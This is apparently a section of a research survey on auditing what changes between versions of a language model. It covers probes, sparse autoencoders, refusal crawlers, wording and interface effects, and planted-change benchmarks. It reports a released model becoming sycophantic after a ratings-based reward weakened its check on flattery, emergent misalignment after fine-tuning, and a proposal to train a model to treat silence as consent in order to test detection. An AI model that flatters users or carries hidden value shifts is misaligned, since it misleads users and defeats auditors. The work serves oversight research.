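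Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the release evaluations measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but nobody had located the change, and OpenAI released the model because the other results were positive.

The cause is also uncertain. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, the changes together had weakened the reward signal that kept sycophancy in check. To test this, OpenAI would have to train versions of the model with different combinations of the changes, much as the causal methods replace mechanisms one at a time.

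The 40-concept test could have detected this update only if the list had included sycophancy or something close to it. The prompts would also have had to include users with opinions, doubts or strong feelings, because a neutral question gives a model little opportunity to flatter.

### Could the prompts miss the affected region?

This problem also occurs beyond sycophancy. The output comparison by Kempf and colleagues missed a model's assumption that its users were women, because few prompts elicited it. Even prompts on the relevant subject can differ in how much they reveal. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) compared scores for each question before and after fine-tuning and found that misalignment varied across questions.

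One reply is to search for the region instead of fixing all the prompts in advance. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) tested an automatic crawler that looks for topics a model refuses to discuss. For one model, Tulu 3, the researchers knew from the training data which requests it should refuse. Inserting each topic into a simple question detected refusals on explicitly sensitive subjects such as fraud, but missed refusals that depend on the kind of request, such as asking the model for its personal preferences. The crawler found these when the researchers had it write a realistic prompt for each topic first.

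A crawler could run on both versions of the system and collect requests that only one of them refuses. The analyst would then need new prompts of the same kind to test the difference.

Another reply is to look at activations, which may change even when the answers don't. Wang and colleagues repeated their first step using only the fine-tuning data, without the 44 prompts. The toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still among the 100 whose activations had increased most. However, an outside auditor rarely has the training data, and the team did not test whether the later steps would work without known bad behaviour.

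### Does a probe mean the same thing in the new version?

An analyst could train a probe for harm on the old version and use it to read the new one. If the new version represents harm differently, the probe may misread it. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) tested this on four base models. Tsatsos trained each probe to separate unsafe from safe requests, then applied it unchanged to two successors, one chat-tuned and one distilled, meaning trained on reasoning texts written by a stronger model. Many of the prompts used alarming words innocently, for example in a question about how to kill a Python process.

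The direction separating safe from unsafe requests turned by 17° to 35°, but the probes remained about as accurate. Their ROC-AUC was 0.88 to 0.93 on the base models and changed by −0.011 to +0.027 on the successors. On prompts from other sources, it changed by −0.015 to +0.053.

A rotated direction is therefore poor evidence that a version treats a concept differently. Tsatsos also measured 38 directions unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How". Distillation rotated most of them about as much as the safety direction, so reporting every concept whose direction rotated would mean reporting nearly all of them.

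The probes kept their ranking of prompts, but their thresholds transferred poorly. They flagged 29% to 42% of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests on the base models, and 38% to 68% on the distilled successors. An auditor who only counted flagged requests might conclude that the new version represents more requests as harmful, when the threshold may no longer fit. The false alarms also suggest that the probes partly detect alarming language rather than harm.

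Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) measured the similarity between a model's activations before and after fine-tuning, where 1 means the same direction. Similarity stayed above 0.96 for the raw activations, but fell as low as 0.557 for the latents produced by passing those activations through an autoencoder from the old model. The autoencoder may have revealed important changes that the raw comparison hid, or it may have magnified small ones, and we can't tell which from similarity scores alone.

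Even an accurate probe doesn't show how a model uses a concept. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?* (2026) found that the direction that best detects a concept is not the one that best changes the model's behaviour, so it helps to check probes against behaviour. In Kaplan's experiments, readings along directions taken from the original models tracked the harmful share of the training data, and the models' answers changed with these readings in Llama and in Qwen with reasoning off. He used code from *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026), whose monitor, by his account, distinguished harmful from harmless fine-tuning almost perfectly on kinds of data it had not seen. Directions from the original model can therefore stay useful after strong, deliberate changes, but whether they also work for a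 subtle shift in one concept is untested.

### Changed wording is not changed values

Two versions of a model may express the same judgement differently. The WildChat answers that made models more neutral came from GPT-3.5, which tended to avoid taking sides. A model trained on them may have learned a cautious way of answering rather than a new view of immigration.

The wording of a question can also change a model's answer. In *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026), language models judged moral dilemmas on a scale, and the researchers reworded some of the dilemmas twice. A model's most common answer was the same for all three wordings in only 50% to 75% of the reworded dilemmas. The models' ranking of the dilemmas was more stable, with a rank correlation of at least 0.87. An analyst should therefore test both versions of the system with the same wordings, include several wordings of each case, and trust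 a shift across many cases more than a change in one.

A different setting can also make an AI system appear to have changed. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) switched reasoning on and off in five models and found that this changed 1% to 9% of their moral verdicts. The ethical theory that the models named as their reason changed more often than the verdict did. In GPT-5.5, for example, 6% of verdicts and 11% of the named theories changed. Comparing stated reasons would therefore exaggerate the difference in decisions.

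*Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) describes a more extreme case. One model refused all 15 times it was asked in its chat interface to rate the reliability of a pseudo-scientific claim about human populations. The same version gave a score of 25 every time through the programming interface. A model from another family also refused to rate such claims, and both refusals weakened in the next release. An auditor who tested the old version in one interface and the new version in the other could mistake a difference between interfaces for an effect of the update.

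Comparing decisions instead of phrasing avoids part of this problem, but a decision isn't always a clear yes or no. In RefusalBench, nine of 18 models responded to dangerous requests with warnings but still gave some help. If an update turned full answers into partial answers like these, a count of refusals would show no change.

### Planted changes as a substitute for ground truth

When a company updates a model, nobody has a complete list of the concepts the model now treats differently, so an auditor can't tell how many a localization method missed. When researchers plant the changes themselves, they have such a list, at least for the changes they intended.

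To try to change models' opinions, Bhatia and colleagues had a language model write one supporting and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts on their 11 topics, then trained models to prefer one side. The result depended on the training algorithm. When they rewarded supporting answers on immigration, one algorithm raised Llama's probability of support by 0.53 and another left it unchanged. Researchers therefore have to confirm that training changed a model's opinion before they can conclude that a method missed the change.

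Planted changes may also be too easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* showed that training on a single subject leaves traces that largely disappear when researchers mix in other data. A realistic benchmark would therefore hide the planted change in a broad update. For example, researchers could train a model to count silence as consent, along with thousands of ordinary examples about other subjects. They could train a second model on the ordinary examples alone, to measure false alarms, and then test how well each method identifies which of the 40 concepts changed. Other versions, trained to give consent less weight but apply it to the same cases, would test whether a method can distinguish a change in what counts as consent from a change in how much consent matters.
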